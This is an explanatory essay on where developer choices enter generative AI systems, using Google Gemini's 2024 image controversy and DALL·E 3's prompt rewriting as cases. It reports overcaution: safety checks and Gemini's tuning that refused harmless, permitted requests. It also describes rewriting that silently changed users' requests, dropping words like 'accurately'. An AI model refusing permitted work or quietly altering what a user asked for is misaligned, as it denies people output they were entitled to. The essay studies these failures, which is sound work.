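# Do a generative system's outputs reflect its developers' priorities?

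## Where choices enter a generative system, and what the dispute is about

A generative AI system is a program that makes new text, images or other media on request. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, make the best-known systems, which fail unevenly. An image generator draws one kind of couple but not another, or makes nearly every doctor a man. A chatbot discusses one government's record but declines to discuss another's. When users complain, the company tends to blame the technology. Critics hold the company responsible, arguing that its staff picked the data, wrote the rules and decided what to test before release.

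A generative system is a chain of parts built by different people at different times, and a failure can start in any of them. Part of the dispute comes from treating the system as one object.

### One request, from data to picture

Suppose a user types "a doctor with a patient" into a commercial image generator. The prompt doesn't specify sex, age, race, clothing or country. A system's default is what it shows when a request leaves an attribute unspecified, and many people have shaped that default before the user types anything.

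The longest-standing influence is the training data, the captioned pictures a model learns from. Company staff choose the sources. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a public report on that image model's risks and safeguards, lists publicly available and licensed pictures. For a much newer product, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists material from the public internet, business partners, users, human trainers and researchers. But photographers and caption writers, for reasons of their own, had already determined how doctors were depicted online. According to Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it*, Bloomberg found in 2023 that only 7% of the "doctor" images from Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image model, showed women. Women make up 39% of doctors in the United States. The 7% figure describes a finished model, so it doesn't show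 how much of the skew was in the photographs and how much the training added.

The company runs a training filter, a program that removes items from the data before the model learns from them. Somebody decides what the filter should catch and how readily it should discard a doubtful picture. OpenAI filtered DALL·E 3's data for graphic sex and violence and for some hate symbols. A gore filter on a strict setting will also remove photographs of surgery, so it matters even to a request as mild as this one.

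For the training itself, engineers choose the type of model, its size and how long to train it. DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model, which starts from visual noise and removes it in steps, guided by the text. The generator that OpenAI built into its GPT-4o model in 2025 is autoregressive, so it produces an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. The model learns which pictures go with which words, without anyone writing a rule about doctors, and it fills the gaps in a request with whatever was common in its training data.

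Initial training produces a base model. Post-training then shapes how the finished model behaves, including what it refuses. During post-training, staff choose the examples and decide which responses count as good. In its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it planned to use more diverse post-training examples to remedy its lopsided defaults.

The next two stages, the system prompt and prompt rewriting, involve text that the user seldom sees. The system prompt is the maker's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's request. In prompt rewriting, a language model changes or expands the request before anything makes an image. In the 2023 version of ChatGPT, the language model GPT-4 read the instructions and the request, then wrote a longer prompt for DALL·E 3 to draw. When a small group of testers used an early version, OpenAI found that the people in their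 pictures were mostly white, young and female. It changed the instructions so that GPT-4 would write more varied people into the prompt. OpenAI said it had "consciously chosen" to portray groups more diversely when the request didn't specify who was in them.

In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) read the longer prompts that DALL·E 3's language model wrote from their requests. The model wrote "a diverse group" when they asked for "a group of rich people", but added no such word when they asked for "rich people". They also requested "a successful person" twenty times and got twenty people who looked white, male and young. The rewritten prompts had specified tailored suits and city offices but nothing about race, sex or age, so those traits came from the image model. In a picture of a doctor with a patient, the consulting room could likewise come from one part of the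 system and the faces from another.

The default also depends on which requests are counted. The testers' 2023 pictures mostly showed women, but when OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 in 2025 with requests for a single person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", 86% of the people shown were men. Both the requests and the instructions had changed between the two counts, and a critic could cite either count.

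Outsiders cannot always see the rewritten prompt, as Baum and Villasenor could. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, Imagen models rewrite prompts unless the developer turns the feature off, and they return the new wording only when the original has fewer than 30 words. Newer products do more than add adjectives. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and reason about a short request before the model generates the image.

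The last choices concern how to check the request and the finished image. Policy staff write the rules, and engineers choose how strictly to apply them. With Images 2.5, a language model first checks whether the request breaks a rule. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its policies, then checks everything that goes into the image generator and the image it produces. Each check can lead to a refusal, meaning a response that declines the request or returns no image.

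Stricter checks also block some permitted requests, and OpenAI has published measurements of this effect for one check. It ran the GPT-4o generator with and without the chat model's refusals, on thousands of conversations in which testers had tried to break the rules. Adding the refusals raised the share of safe results from 95.5% to 97.1%. It also cut the share of permitted requests that the system served from 94.1% to 85.6%, so wrongful refusals more than doubled. On prompts that resembled ordinary use, that share fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. This kind of check may explain why a user's innocent request for a picture of a doctor examining a patient is refused.

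Businesses that build on a generative system also shape its outputs. A business using Imagen can choose whether images may show no people, only adults, or people of all ages, and can pick one of four safety filter strengths, according to a copy of the documentation on Mintlify, a site that hosts software manuals. If a clinic's website uses the adults-only setting and so cannot generate a picture of a paediatrician with a child, the clinic's web developer is the person to ask about that restriction.

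Choices enter a chatbot at nearly the same stages as an image generator. The company collects and filters text, then trains a base model to continue a passage with likely next words. Post-training matters more than it does in an image generator, because it turns a model that continues text into one that answers, hedges or declines, and the company decides which of those it rewards. The system prompt sets rules for the particular product and is the easiest part to change, since editing it requires no retraining. Separate checks can block a question or an answer. There is mostly no step that rewrites the user's prompt, because the model reads it directly.

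### Four explanations

A capability limit means that the model cannot produce an output, even if its developer's rules allow it. When testers asked DALL·E 3 for a diagram of a molecule in 2023, it produced a chemically incorrect picture, and changing the policy would not have corrected it.

A policy choice is a developer's decision that a system should not produce something, or should produce it in a certain way. For example, OpenAI added a rule to stop its model from imitating the style of a living artist, which the model could otherwise do.

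A side effect is an unintended result of a choice made for another purpose. OpenAI's rewriting step, which was meant to vary the people in pictures, sometimes added people when the user had asked for none. One request for a palace with "tiny potato kings" came back with a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman standing among the potato citizens.

A testing gap is a failure that stayed in the product because nobody checked for it before release.

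Several of these descriptions can fit the same failure because they answer different questions. "Capability limit" describes what the model can do, "policy choice" and "side effect" describe how a decision led to the result, and "testing gap" describes why the result reached the public. Suppose the strict gore filter removed most photographs of operations, and the model therefore cannot draw a surgeon at work. That is a capability limit and a side effect of a choice about gore. If nobody at the company tested a prompt for a surgeon before launch, it is also a testing gap. A spokesperson who calls the failure a technical limitation and a critic who calls it the company's doing would both be right.

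A side effect can go unnoticed only if nobody tests for it. Once a test reveals it, the developer has to fix it or knowingly release the system with it. OpenAI found its potato citizens and published the picture in its own report, so a lack of testing doesn't explain that side effect. When a company measures a side effect and leaves it in place, the effect starts to resemble a policy choice, even though the company didn't set out to produce it.

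### What the argument claims

The critics' case is strongest when it does not assume bad motives. At every stage the company could have done something else, such as licensing other pictures, loosening a filter, training for longer, running another test or delaying the launch. Doing nothing was also a choice, so on this view "technical limitation" describes the point where the company stopped working on a problem. According to *Five views on the foundations of data science*, Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who studies AI, argues that no choice in data science is neutral, and that not looking for bias reflects values as much as trying to remove it does. Testing costs money, so companies test for what they expect to hurt them or their customers. The failures that remain will then fall mostly on people they did not have in mind.

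Journalists often compress all this into a sentence. In The Verge's *Meta’s AI image generator can’t imagine an Asian man with a white woman* (2024), for example, Mia Sato wrote that AI systems reflect the biases of their creators, trainers and data. This summary is ambiguous because "reflect" can mean at least three things.

One claim is that the maker's choices caused the output. This is nearly always true and often easy to show. For example, the varied groups in DALL·E 3's pictures appeared because OpenAI edited the instructions.

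Another claim is that the output reflects the maker's priorities, meaning where it spent attention and money. OpenAI's 2023 report contains unusually direct evidence of this. The company scored several set-ups on how closely they matched its own idea of how the system should vary the people in prompts. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The system scored 60.8 with the original instructions, 64.0 with improved instructions, and 77.1 when a small model trained for the job also rewrote the prompts in a second step. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version, citing "latency, performance, and user experience trade-offs". For the time being, it chose a faster and simpler product over a remedy that was better by its own measure. Baum and Villasenor quote a remark that also concerns priorities. Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher at Stanford, told the Washington Post in 2023 that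 the makers of image generators were "playing whack-a-mole" and responding to whatever drew most attention.

The remaining claim is that the maker wanted the output. The same company's documents are mostly evidence against this. OpenAI presented the humans among the potatoes as a fault in its rewriting. In 2025 it reported that its new generator still favoured men, who made up 79% of the single people it depicted, compared with 86% for DALL·E 3, and named this as a target for further work. The share of white people fell from 90% to 67%. A company can publicly regret a result that suits it, so the change in the numbers is stronger evidence than the regret. Both figures became less skewed, though the one for gender did not change much.

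Evidence of causation cannot establish intent, however much of it a critic collects. A designer's choices cause the faults in a product as surely as the features. If C is the finding that the maker's choices caused the output, then C is about as likely when the maker wanted the output as when it did not:

P(C | wanted) / P(C | not wanted) ≈ 1

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, a likelihood ratio near one leaves the odds almost unchanged. A finding would shift the odds if it were more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Examples include an instruction that explicitly asks for the result, or a company defending the result after newspapers report it or turning down an easy fix.

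Priority lies between the two and needs separate proof that the maker knew of the failure, or could easily have known, and had a remedy it did not use. An omission from a company's documents is weak evidence of this. OpenAI's 2025 addendum gave tables of gender, race and skin tone. The card for Images 2.5, from September 2026, breaks its results down by categories such as sexual content, violence and extremism, and gives no figures on whom the model draws by default. The omission is some evidence of what the company thought worth publishing, but it does not show that nobody measured those defaults.

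### Where the dispute comes from

The argument is older than generative AI. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed three kinds of bias in computer systems, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises in the context of use.

The scheme fits the picture of the doctor fairly well. If hospitals and stock-photo agencies have mostly photographed male doctors, the skew is preexisting and comes from the training data. If the rewriting adds variety only when the request contains "a group of", the skew is technical. If a medical school illustrates a textbook with a generator built for advertising, the harm is emergent, because it arises in a use the designers may never have considered. The scheme sorts bias by its source, and none of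 the three kinds depends on what the designer wanted, so a company can build a system with all three without intending any of them.

Friedman later developed value sensitive design, a method for building chosen values into technology. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* describes it as repeated rounds of conceptual, empirical and technical work. This strengthens the argument from priority. If designers have had a method since the 1990s for considering the people a system affects, a company that doesn't consider them has less excuse for being surprised by the effects.

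Developers can attribute preexisting bias to the data by saying that the model learned from the world as it is. The computer scientist Sara Hooker challenges this defence in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*. She accepts that data matter but argues that a model's design can cause or worsen bias even when the data stay the same. Her examples include the length of training and differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a trained model can reveal about any single record. A model tends to learn common patterns before rare ones, so stopping early reduces accuracy most for groups with few examples. Differential privacy caps the influence of each record and adds noise, which also reduces accuracy most for groups with few records. An engineer who shortens training to save money or uses differential privacy to protect records is therefore also deciding how well the model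 works for minorities, probably without noticing.

Hooker also doubts that better data alone could prevent harm. A company would need to know in advance which sensitive attributes lead to harm and have complete, reliable labels for them across its data. *Bias in the Machine?*, which takes up her argument, adds that developers rarely meet these conditions and that, even when they do, a system can still infer the attributes from other clues.

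*Sex and gender in digital mental health* reports an experiment that bears on Hooker's case. The researcher Sam Rickman took 617 real long-term care records, changed only the pronouns and other gendered words, and gave both versions to each language model with the same instructions. Google's Gemma described cognitive decline and fracture risk objectively in the male version, but softened the same facts into anxiety and emotional sensitivity in the female version. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such gap, so the gap was avoidable and cannot be explained as inherent to the technology. The contrast does not prove Hooker's stronger point, though, because the two companies also trained on different data.

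The management-theory saying "The purpose of a system is what it does" invites people to infer a company's intentions, which neither Friedman and Nissenbaum's scheme nor Hooker's argument requires. It comes from Stafford Beer, a British consultant who saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. In 1979 he gave the example of a car company's slow supply of spare parts, which the company might have seen as a system for keeping little money tied up in stock, but which Beer, waiting for his car, saw as a system for not supplying spare parts. In *Systems*, the technology writer Anil Dash (2024) puts the idea more bluntly, writing that "the machine is never broken" and that one should start by assuming that its outputs are what it was designed to produce.

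Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected in 2025 that the saying is false in the plainest cases. A cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients is trying to cure all of them, but cancer is hard to cure. New York's buses emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, but nobody runs them to produce emissions. The hospital corresponds to a capability limit and the buses to a side effect. Anyone who takes the saying literally rules out both categories before examining any case.

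Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* collects readers' defenses of a more modest version of the saying, which the title abbreviates. They argued that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and the people in charge do not change it, one should consider that some other purpose matters more to them. One commenter pointed to Beer's work as a consultant. When clients defend a failing arrangement by repeating its good intentions, a consultant can use the saying to remind them that carrying on with known results means accepting those results. Alexander agreed that one should consider a hidden purpose, but he denied that this is ever the only explanation. He also thought that calling every accepted drawback a purpose makes the word meaningless.

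Alexander is right that a system's bad effects need not be intended, but his critics are right that those effects can reflect its operator's priorities. A bus company that knows about its emissions and keeps its diesel engines does not want the smoke, but the price it declines to pay for replacements shows something about what it values. This inference holds only if the operator knows about the problem and has an affordable remedy, two conditions the saying omits. AI companies, at least sometimes, have such a remedy when hospitals do not. They can sometimes fix a fault in the system prompt the same day, though a fault in the training data can require a new model. The longer a company leaves an easily fixed fault in place, the weaker the comparison with cancer becomes as a defense.

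Alexander also points out that people who use the saying seldom specify which system they mean. A city's housing bureau can be making homes cheaper while zoning rules and investors make them more expensive. The point also fits companies well. OpenAI wanted its pictures to show varied people and to be generated quickly, and the version it launched in 2023 was a compromise.

### Tests that can tell the explanations apart

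A failure usually needs several conditions at once, so calling one of them the cause takes judgment. Some writers go further and doubt that one can find where a system went wrong. According to an essay in Tech Policy Press, the problem with Amazon's recruitment algorithm, which had put women at a disadvantage, might have been in the training data, the choice of algorithm, the position of women in the technology industry, or the belief that an algorithm can be fair at all. The essay concludes that people who claim to locate such problems are really creating them. But whether a failure disappears when an engineer disables the prompt rewriter is a matter of fact, and six kinds of test yield facts of this sort.

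- Switching one stage off. An investigator disables a single part, such as the rewriting or a safety check, and repeats the request.
- Mirrored prompts. These are two requests that are the same except for the group or attribute named, like Rickman's paired records.
- Comparing products. The same request goes to systems from several makers, which shows whether the failure was avoidable at the time.
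- Comparing a base model with its tuned version. This separates what the model learned from its data from what post-training added, but it requires access to both models.
- Watching change over time. The speed of a repair, and whether it arrived with a new model or between models, hints at what kind of fault it was.
- Reading the maker's documents. System cards, published rules and leaked or released system prompts can reveal what the maker knew and asked for, and they are the most direct evidence about intent.

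Switching a stage off often gives the same result for a policy choice as for a side effect, because the developer introduced the cause in both cases. Investigators have to use documents and mirrored prompts to tell the two apart. They can predict little about the model's behaviour from a testing gap alone, since it concerns what the developer's staff did before release.

| Test | Capability limit | Policy choice | Side effect | Testing gap |
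|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch one stage off | The failure remains | It stops when the stage with the rule is off | It stops when a stage with another purpose is off | No prediction |
| Mirrored prompts | The version rarer in the data fails more | Results differ where a rule draws the line | Results differ though no rule draws that line | Results differ on a pair nobody tried |
| Compare products | Products of the same age fail alike | Products differ as their makers' rules do | Products with the same safeguard or method fail alike | Products whose makers ran the check do better |
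| Base model against tuned version | Both fail | Usually only the tuned version fails | Only the tuned version fails if post-training is the source; both fail if a training filter is | No prediction |
| Change over time | Gradual gains with new models | A sudden change when the rule changes | It lasts until the maker adjusts the stage | A quick repair after complaints, if the remedy is cheap |
| Maker's documents | An admitted limitation | A stated rule or instruction | A stated purpose that does not include the result | No reported test for the failure |

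## Google Gemini's images of people in 2024

The best-known dispute over such a failure concerns Gemini, the Google chatbot formerly known as Bard. Google added an image generator to it in early February 2024 and disabled images of people about three weeks later. Users had found that Gemini drew Black and Asian soldiers in the army of Nazi Germany and often would not draw white people when asked. Google published an explanation within days, several prominent critics gave a different one, and some Google employees talked to journalists.

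### From launch to pause and back

Peter Gostev, an AI specialist outside Google, identified the likely cause before most people noticed the problem. About two weeks before the pause, he posted a prompt on LinkedIn that made Gemini display the text it submitted when generating images. According to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, Gostev noticed that Google's changes to a user's prompt explicitly mentioned different ethnicities, and suggested that the changes overcompensated for bias in the training data.

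The pictures, which spread on X around 20 February, came from ordinary requests for images of Vikings, popes and the Founding Fathers of the United States. Fortune (2024) quoted a former Google engineer who found it "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. When asked for a US senator from the 1800s, Gemini offered "diverse" senators and produced images of what appeared to be three women of colour and an Asian American man, according to a report in The Verge excerpted on downes.ca.

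The Verge's reporter could not get Gemini to produce images of German soldiers or officials from the Nazi period, or of "an American president from the 1800s". Some of these refusals may have been blocks that Google added hastily after the complaints began. Others concerned race. The Daily Dot described a user who posted a refusal in which Gemini objected to "focusing solely on the happiness of specific racial groups". The same user said that asking for "happy black people" produced a result. This is close to a comparison of two prompts that differ only in the race named, but it relies on one person's word and perhaps on one attempt.

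In its first public reply, Google cheerfully called the complaints "part of the alignment process" and asked for more, as VentureBeat's *Google Gemini's wokeness sparks debate over AI censorship* reported. On 21 February its communications team wrote that showing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". The next morning the company paused Gemini's images of people, according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*. Users then turned to Gemini's written answers, which had related problems. Google patched only some of them, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *The Gemini Incident Continues*.

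By the end of the month, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had written to staff that some responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable". The letter leaked, and Fortune (2024) quoted it. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell in a sell-off that another Fortune report (2024) put at $90 billion.

Google restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people six months later, with a new image model. On 28 August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that paying users would get the feature over the following days, in English only at first. The company ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, depictions of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. None of these limits concerns race or history, for which Google instead cited technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers try to make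 a system fail. Because the image model changed at the same time, outsiders could not tell from the pictures which of these changes had made the difference.

### What Google admitted

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account on 23 February 2024 in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He added that the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts.

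Raghavan defended the policy choice behind the tuning. Gemini has users all over the world, he argued, so someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably does not want to see one ethnicity every time. The images of senators were a side effect of this policy. Google meant the rule for prompts that did not specify what people should look like, but the system also applied it when the prompt named a century or a country that already implied much about their appearance.

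"Tuning" usually means post-training, but most of the outside evidence points to prompt rewriting. Gostev had apparently seen the words added to prompts. A news report in the AI Incident Database inferred from the results that Gemini was adding terms such as "South Asian" and "non-binary". Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* also blamed the chatbot, which passed its own version of each request to the image model. The Australian Academy of the Humanities cautioned that outsiders did not know for certain whether Gemini rewrote prompts.

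Both descriptions could be right. *Google's Culture of Fear*, by Mike Solana, appeared in Pirate Wires, a news site hostile to corporate diversity programmes. Drawing on unnamed employees, it described a small language model used only to rewrite image prompts. Engineers had reportedly trained this model on examples that another model wrote while following several pages of diversity instructions. It would turn "Show me an auto mechanic" into a list of mechanics of different races and sexes. If this account is accurate, the model Google tuned was the rewriter. Changing its behaviour would probably have required retraining, so a same-day repair was less likely than with a written instruction.

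It is harder to tell where the growing caution came from. Raghavan wrote that it happened "over time", but a released model's behaviour changes only when staff retrain it, edit its instructions or adjust the checks around it. Either the caution grew during development, when testers could have noticed it, or staff made the system stricter in the three weeks after launch. The refusals that users posted included written reasons, so they probably came from the language model rather than the image generator.

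Caution alone also doesn't explain why requests for white people seem to have fared worse than requests for Black people. If the model had only become overly cautious about race, both should have failed. An instruction to show a range of people could produce the difference if the model treated a request for only white people as violating the instruction and a request for only Black people as fulfilling it. Platformer attributed the refusals to the rewriting of prompts, so the two faults Raghavan described may have had the same cause. By the rule he stated, a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that, which would make the refusals malfunctions rather than policy, but he stated the rule only after the scandal.

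Raghavan also distinguished the Gemini app from Google's other products and from Imagen 2, the model that drew the pictures. This distinction benefits Google commercially by keeping the trouble away from Google Search. If the fault lay in the app, Imagen 2 could draw a white senator when plainly asked for one, and the failure was not due to a limit in what the image generator could do. A developer with direct access to Imagen 2 could have tested this by sending it the same prompts with the rewriting turned off.

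By Raghavan's own account, the images of senators resulted from a step that Google built on purpose. Hallucinations, the falsehoods that language models make up, therefore had little to do with the case, though he was right to call them "a known challenge" near the end of his post.

### Culture, common sense or haste

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, first blamed timidity, saying that Google had feared bad press about biased pictures and overcorrected. He changed his mind within a week, after seeing Gemini's written answers. Gemini would not help promote meat or sell a goldfish, and it gave no clear answer on whether more harm had come from Hitler or from the repeal of net neutrality, the rules requiring equal treatment of internet traffic. Thompson reasoned that a timid company would not put out such opinions, which seemed to share one political outlook. He concluded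 that a search monopoly had sheltered Google's staff until they felt obliged to tell users what to believe, and he called for the removal of the managers responsible, including Pichai.

The theory of culture that Thompson draws on, from the organisational scholar Edgar Schein, assumes much less than this. Schein argued that a group's basic assumptions become so hard to question that its members misread events that contradict them. Thompson's example is Microsoft, whose employees held a mock funeral for the iPhone when they finished Windows Phone 7, though none of them wanted to lose the phone market. Google's staff could likewise have released a system that drew Black Nazi soldiers without wanting it to. They only had to worry about pictures with too many white people and never check for pictures with too few. This milder version fits Raghavan's account and explains why so many employees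 missed such obvious failures.

Critics often cite the forecaster Nate Silver for the view that Google wanted the result, because he wrote that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed". In the rest of his post, which Thompson quotes, Silver discussed the release. He pointed out that Vikings and hockey players are "the base case, not an edge case", and asked how such a large company had approved a product that behaved so predictably.

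The evidence for the stronger claim, that Google wanted the images users saw, is weak. Fox Business' *Google Gemini backlash exposes comments from employees* collected old political remarks by staff, including one Gemini worker's delight at Joe Biden's election in 2020. These remarks show what some employees thought, but they are weak evidence of how Google decided Gemini should depict a pope. Google also paused the feature quickly and never defended the historical pictures, which counts against the claim. Baum and Villasenor note that Meta's image generator was also criticized for racially diverse Founding Fathers, which an explanation specific to Google's culture would not account for. One could reply that the two companies hire from the same city and so may share a culture. But they may also have used similar fixes for the same skewed data, which would explain the resemblance without any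 politics.

In *Has Google gone too woke?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, called Gemini "just lousy software". He approved of Google's attempt to correct the opposite bias. He thought the instruction was reasonable but the system could not apply it sensibly. He argued that the training data mix old photographs with new ones, so the model has no reliable picture of the present, and that it cannot distinguish a request for the crew of Apollo 11 from a request for astronauts in general. GZERO Media's *AI doesn't understand race or history* made a similar argument.

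This explanation fits the senators well. Gemini's caption mentioned the 1800s, so the system had the date but didn't use it. The explanation fits the refusals less well, since drawing a happy white person requires no knowledge of history. Marcus also expected little improvement soon, but he underestimated what developers could add. By 2026 OpenAI was selling an image product that could search the web and reason about a request before drawing.

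A later experiment supports part of his case. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) tested several existing methods for reducing bias on a version of Stable Diffusion, generating images of people in 30 occupations. They sorted the faces into light, medium and dark skin and aimed for a third of each. One method, EntiGen, which varies the wording of the prompt, produced 77.9% dark-skinned faces for high-status jobs and 92.9% for low-status ones, which was further from the target than with no correction. Nizam and Davis think this happened because people seldom write "light-skinned" in photo captions, so those words have little effect on the model, while words for dark skin have a strong one. Imagen 2 is a different model and may have responded differently. But an engineer who asked for an even mix could have got a very uneven one without wanting it, though this doesn't explain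 why nobody looked at the output.

The remaining explanation is haste. Dave Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable with a lot of work, which the people at Google "probably weren't given resources to do correctly in the time available". In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, a former employee said that executives took shortcuts after ChatGPT set off a "code red" at the company, that promotion depended on launching things, and that nothing forced the generative AI team to work with the fairness team. Google's remedies are consistent with this. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned, and the August announcement briefly mentioned improved evaluation sets. Late in 2025, insiders told Big Technology that Pichai's reorganisation and his tone after the mistakes of 2024 had led to fewer embarrassments, though they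 had an interest in thinking so.

People close to the project told Solana that somebody had warned the team about "overdiversification" before the launch. One of them estimated that "probably half of our engineering hours" went on diversity. If the warning was real, people at Google knew about the problem and the company released the product anyway, so the failure was not strictly a testing gap. The estimate, if roughly right, also qualifies Willner's guess about resources, because the team had plenty of time to widen the range of people and apparently little to check where the range should stop. Both claims come from anonymous sources, through a writer who had already called Gemini an anti-white lunatic. Yet Solana concluded that the greater problem was that nobody was in charge, not that zealots ran the project. He judged the politics a symptom, and none of his sources could name a person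 responsible.

Politicians asked for better evidence. In a press release of 2 March, distributed by Publicnow (2024), the House Judiciary Committee asked for all of Alphabet's documents on the inputs and content moderation for Gemini's images, and for interviews with Jack Krawczyk, the product director for Gemini, and Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation team. The Committee suspected the executive branch of using Google as a proxy to suppress speech. A letter published by Senator Lummis's office asked Google to explain the decisions behind the pictures and how it would change its training to catch such faults before future releases. These requests show what the politicians suspected, but they are not evidence of what Google's files contained. The evidence on whether Google knew of the faults beforehand still comes from Solana's unnamed sources.

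The facts support the conclusion that Google deliberately set a default that applied more broadly than it intended, and launched the product too early. Google's denial that it wanted the result is weak evidence alone, because the company had reason to deny it whether or not it was true. The denial is believable because the result badly harmed the company and brought it no benefit.

The case for misplaced priorities is much stronger and does not depend on the leaked warning. OpenAI had been inserting hidden diversity terms into prompts since July 2022, and Marcus had found a similar oddity involving Jewish presidents in an OpenAI product about a year before Gemini's trouble. Google could easily have known what to look for. It could also have avoided the problem simply by launching the image generator without the ability to depict people, a restriction it imposed on 22 February, after the complaints.

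### Someone has to choose the mix

Gemini would not have been neutral without the correction. A picture of "a doctor" has to show someone of some skin colour, and if no one at Google chooses the proportions, they come from the training data. Maximising variety in every image is no better as a general rule. Baum and Villasenor give the example of street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo, which are realistic only if the crowds look roughly like the people of those cities.

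Nizam and Davis propose a method called target-based prompting, which still requires a choice about how to represent groups but makes that choice visible. The user sets a target for the share of pictures each group should get. The target can be equal shares, national or world statistics, or any other mix. For a target based on statistics, a language model looks up the figures, cites sources and gives a confidence score. In one example for "doctor", it returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. The system then writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the pictures accordingly. Where no good statistics exist, as for "a smiling person", it uses equal shares of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised.

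Because the target is on record, anyone can check the result against it. If q is the share that a group should have and p is the share it got, the error is the sum over all the groups:

E = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

A set of pictures that matches the target exactly scores zero. If the target is a third for each of three skin-tone groups, a set showing only light-skinned people scores about 0.67.

In the main experiment, 69% of the people shown in high-status jobs had the second-lightest skin type before the intervention, and under 2% had either of the two darkest. With equal shares as the target, those figures became 27% and 30%. The shares moved in the intended direction on all four image models that Nizam and Davis tried, but their summary percentages should be read with care. For high-status jobs on DALL·E 2, they report that the error fell by 80.3%, but a fall from 0.0371 to 0.0168 is a 55% drop.

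The method works better for fifty pictures than for four because it rounds each group's allocation to the nearest whole picture. With the doctor figures, a batch of four always contains two White doctors, one Asian doctor, one from the remaining groups and no Black doctors, and a user who wants a single picture always gets a White doctor. A system could draw the group at random instead, but then any single picture can look like a mistake to someone who doesn't know the target. The method also relies on official statistics, which count race, while the experiment measured skin tone. None of the 36 prompts was historical, so Nizam and Davis did not test the method on the kind of request that embarrassed Google.

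Nizam and Davis do not claim to know which target is right, and they acknowledge that a user could set one that excludes a group altogether. Most people will never open the setting, so the developer still decides for them, as Nizam and Davis did when they made worldwide statistics the usual default in their experiments. Raghavan's post gave no figures for the "range of people" that Google was aiming for. If Google had published a target, anyone could have counted the faces in Gemini's pictures of dog-walkers and football players and found out whether the system had overshot, as Google maintained, or had done "exactly as instructed", as Silver claimed.

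## DALL-E 3's farms and the rewriting of prompts

Gemini's users could not turn off its prompt rewriting to see what the image model would draw without it. Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025) managed to do this with DALL·E 3, the OpenAI model that used to make ChatGPT's pictures. For their preprint, *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, they asked it for thousands of pictures of dairy and pig farms. Nearly all the animals were outdoors, even in pictures that were supposed to be realistic, until the researchers stopped the rewriting.

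### Why OpenAI rewrote prompts

Most people type short requests that leave details unspecified. Besides using GPT-4's rewriting to vary the people in pictures, OpenAI wanted it to improve these requests by "filling in interesting details to generate a more compelling image". GPT-4 also enforced the company's rules by removing the names of public figures and describing branded goods in generic terms. In an early trial with more than 100,000 requests, OpenAI had counted about 3,500 images of public figures, and the model sometimes drew public figures when nobody had named them.

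OpenAI printed one version of GPT-4's instructions in a 2023 research paper by James Betker and colleagues. According to Sheng and colleagues, GPT-4 had to "upsample" short requests into detailed, descriptive ones. OpenAI has not published the full rules, so outsiders don't know whether they mentioned animals. It did warn that rewriting might change a prompt's meaning, carry biases of its own or go against what the user wanted.

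Programmers who accessed DALL·E 3 through its API, the interface that lets other software use a model, got the rewritten prompt back with each image and could read about the rewriting in OpenAI's documentation. Sheng and colleagues complain that OpenAI did not tell the far larger number of people who used ChatGPT's website or app that their prompts were being rewritten.

VISST's *Guest speaker Sky Sheng*, a blog post about a talk Sheng gave to students, includes an example of what those people were missing. The user asked for an image that "accurately represents the reality of what most dairy farms look like". GPT-4 rewrote this as a request for a typical dairy landscape in the daytime, with Holstein cows on lush grass, a red barn with white trim and rolling hills. It also added workers of both sexes and "diverse ethnic backgrounds", milking the cows by machine. GPT-4 added the interesting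 details and varied people, as OpenAI intended, but dropped the words "accurately" and "reality".

### Forty-eight requests, a hundred pictures each

Sheng and colleagues wrote three requests for each of two types of farm. One was plain ("A dairy farm."), one asked for a "typical" farm, and one asked for the reality of what most such farms look like. They sent each request without a country and with each of three countries that keep many of the animals. They also sent every version with and without a sentence meant to stop the rewriting, which made 48 prompts (2 × 3 × 4 × 2). They generated 100 images for each prompt, or 4,800 in all, using a separate API call for every image so that no request could influence the next.

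The sentence used to block rewriting came from OpenAI's documentation. In it, the user says they are testing very simple prompts and asks the system to add no detail and "just use it AS-IS". OpenAI warned that this would not always work, so the researchers also recorded the prompt that DALL·E 3 actually received. GPT-4o then labelled the pictures as outdoor, indoor or unclear. Sheng reviewed all the pictures and corrected 4.8% of the labels.

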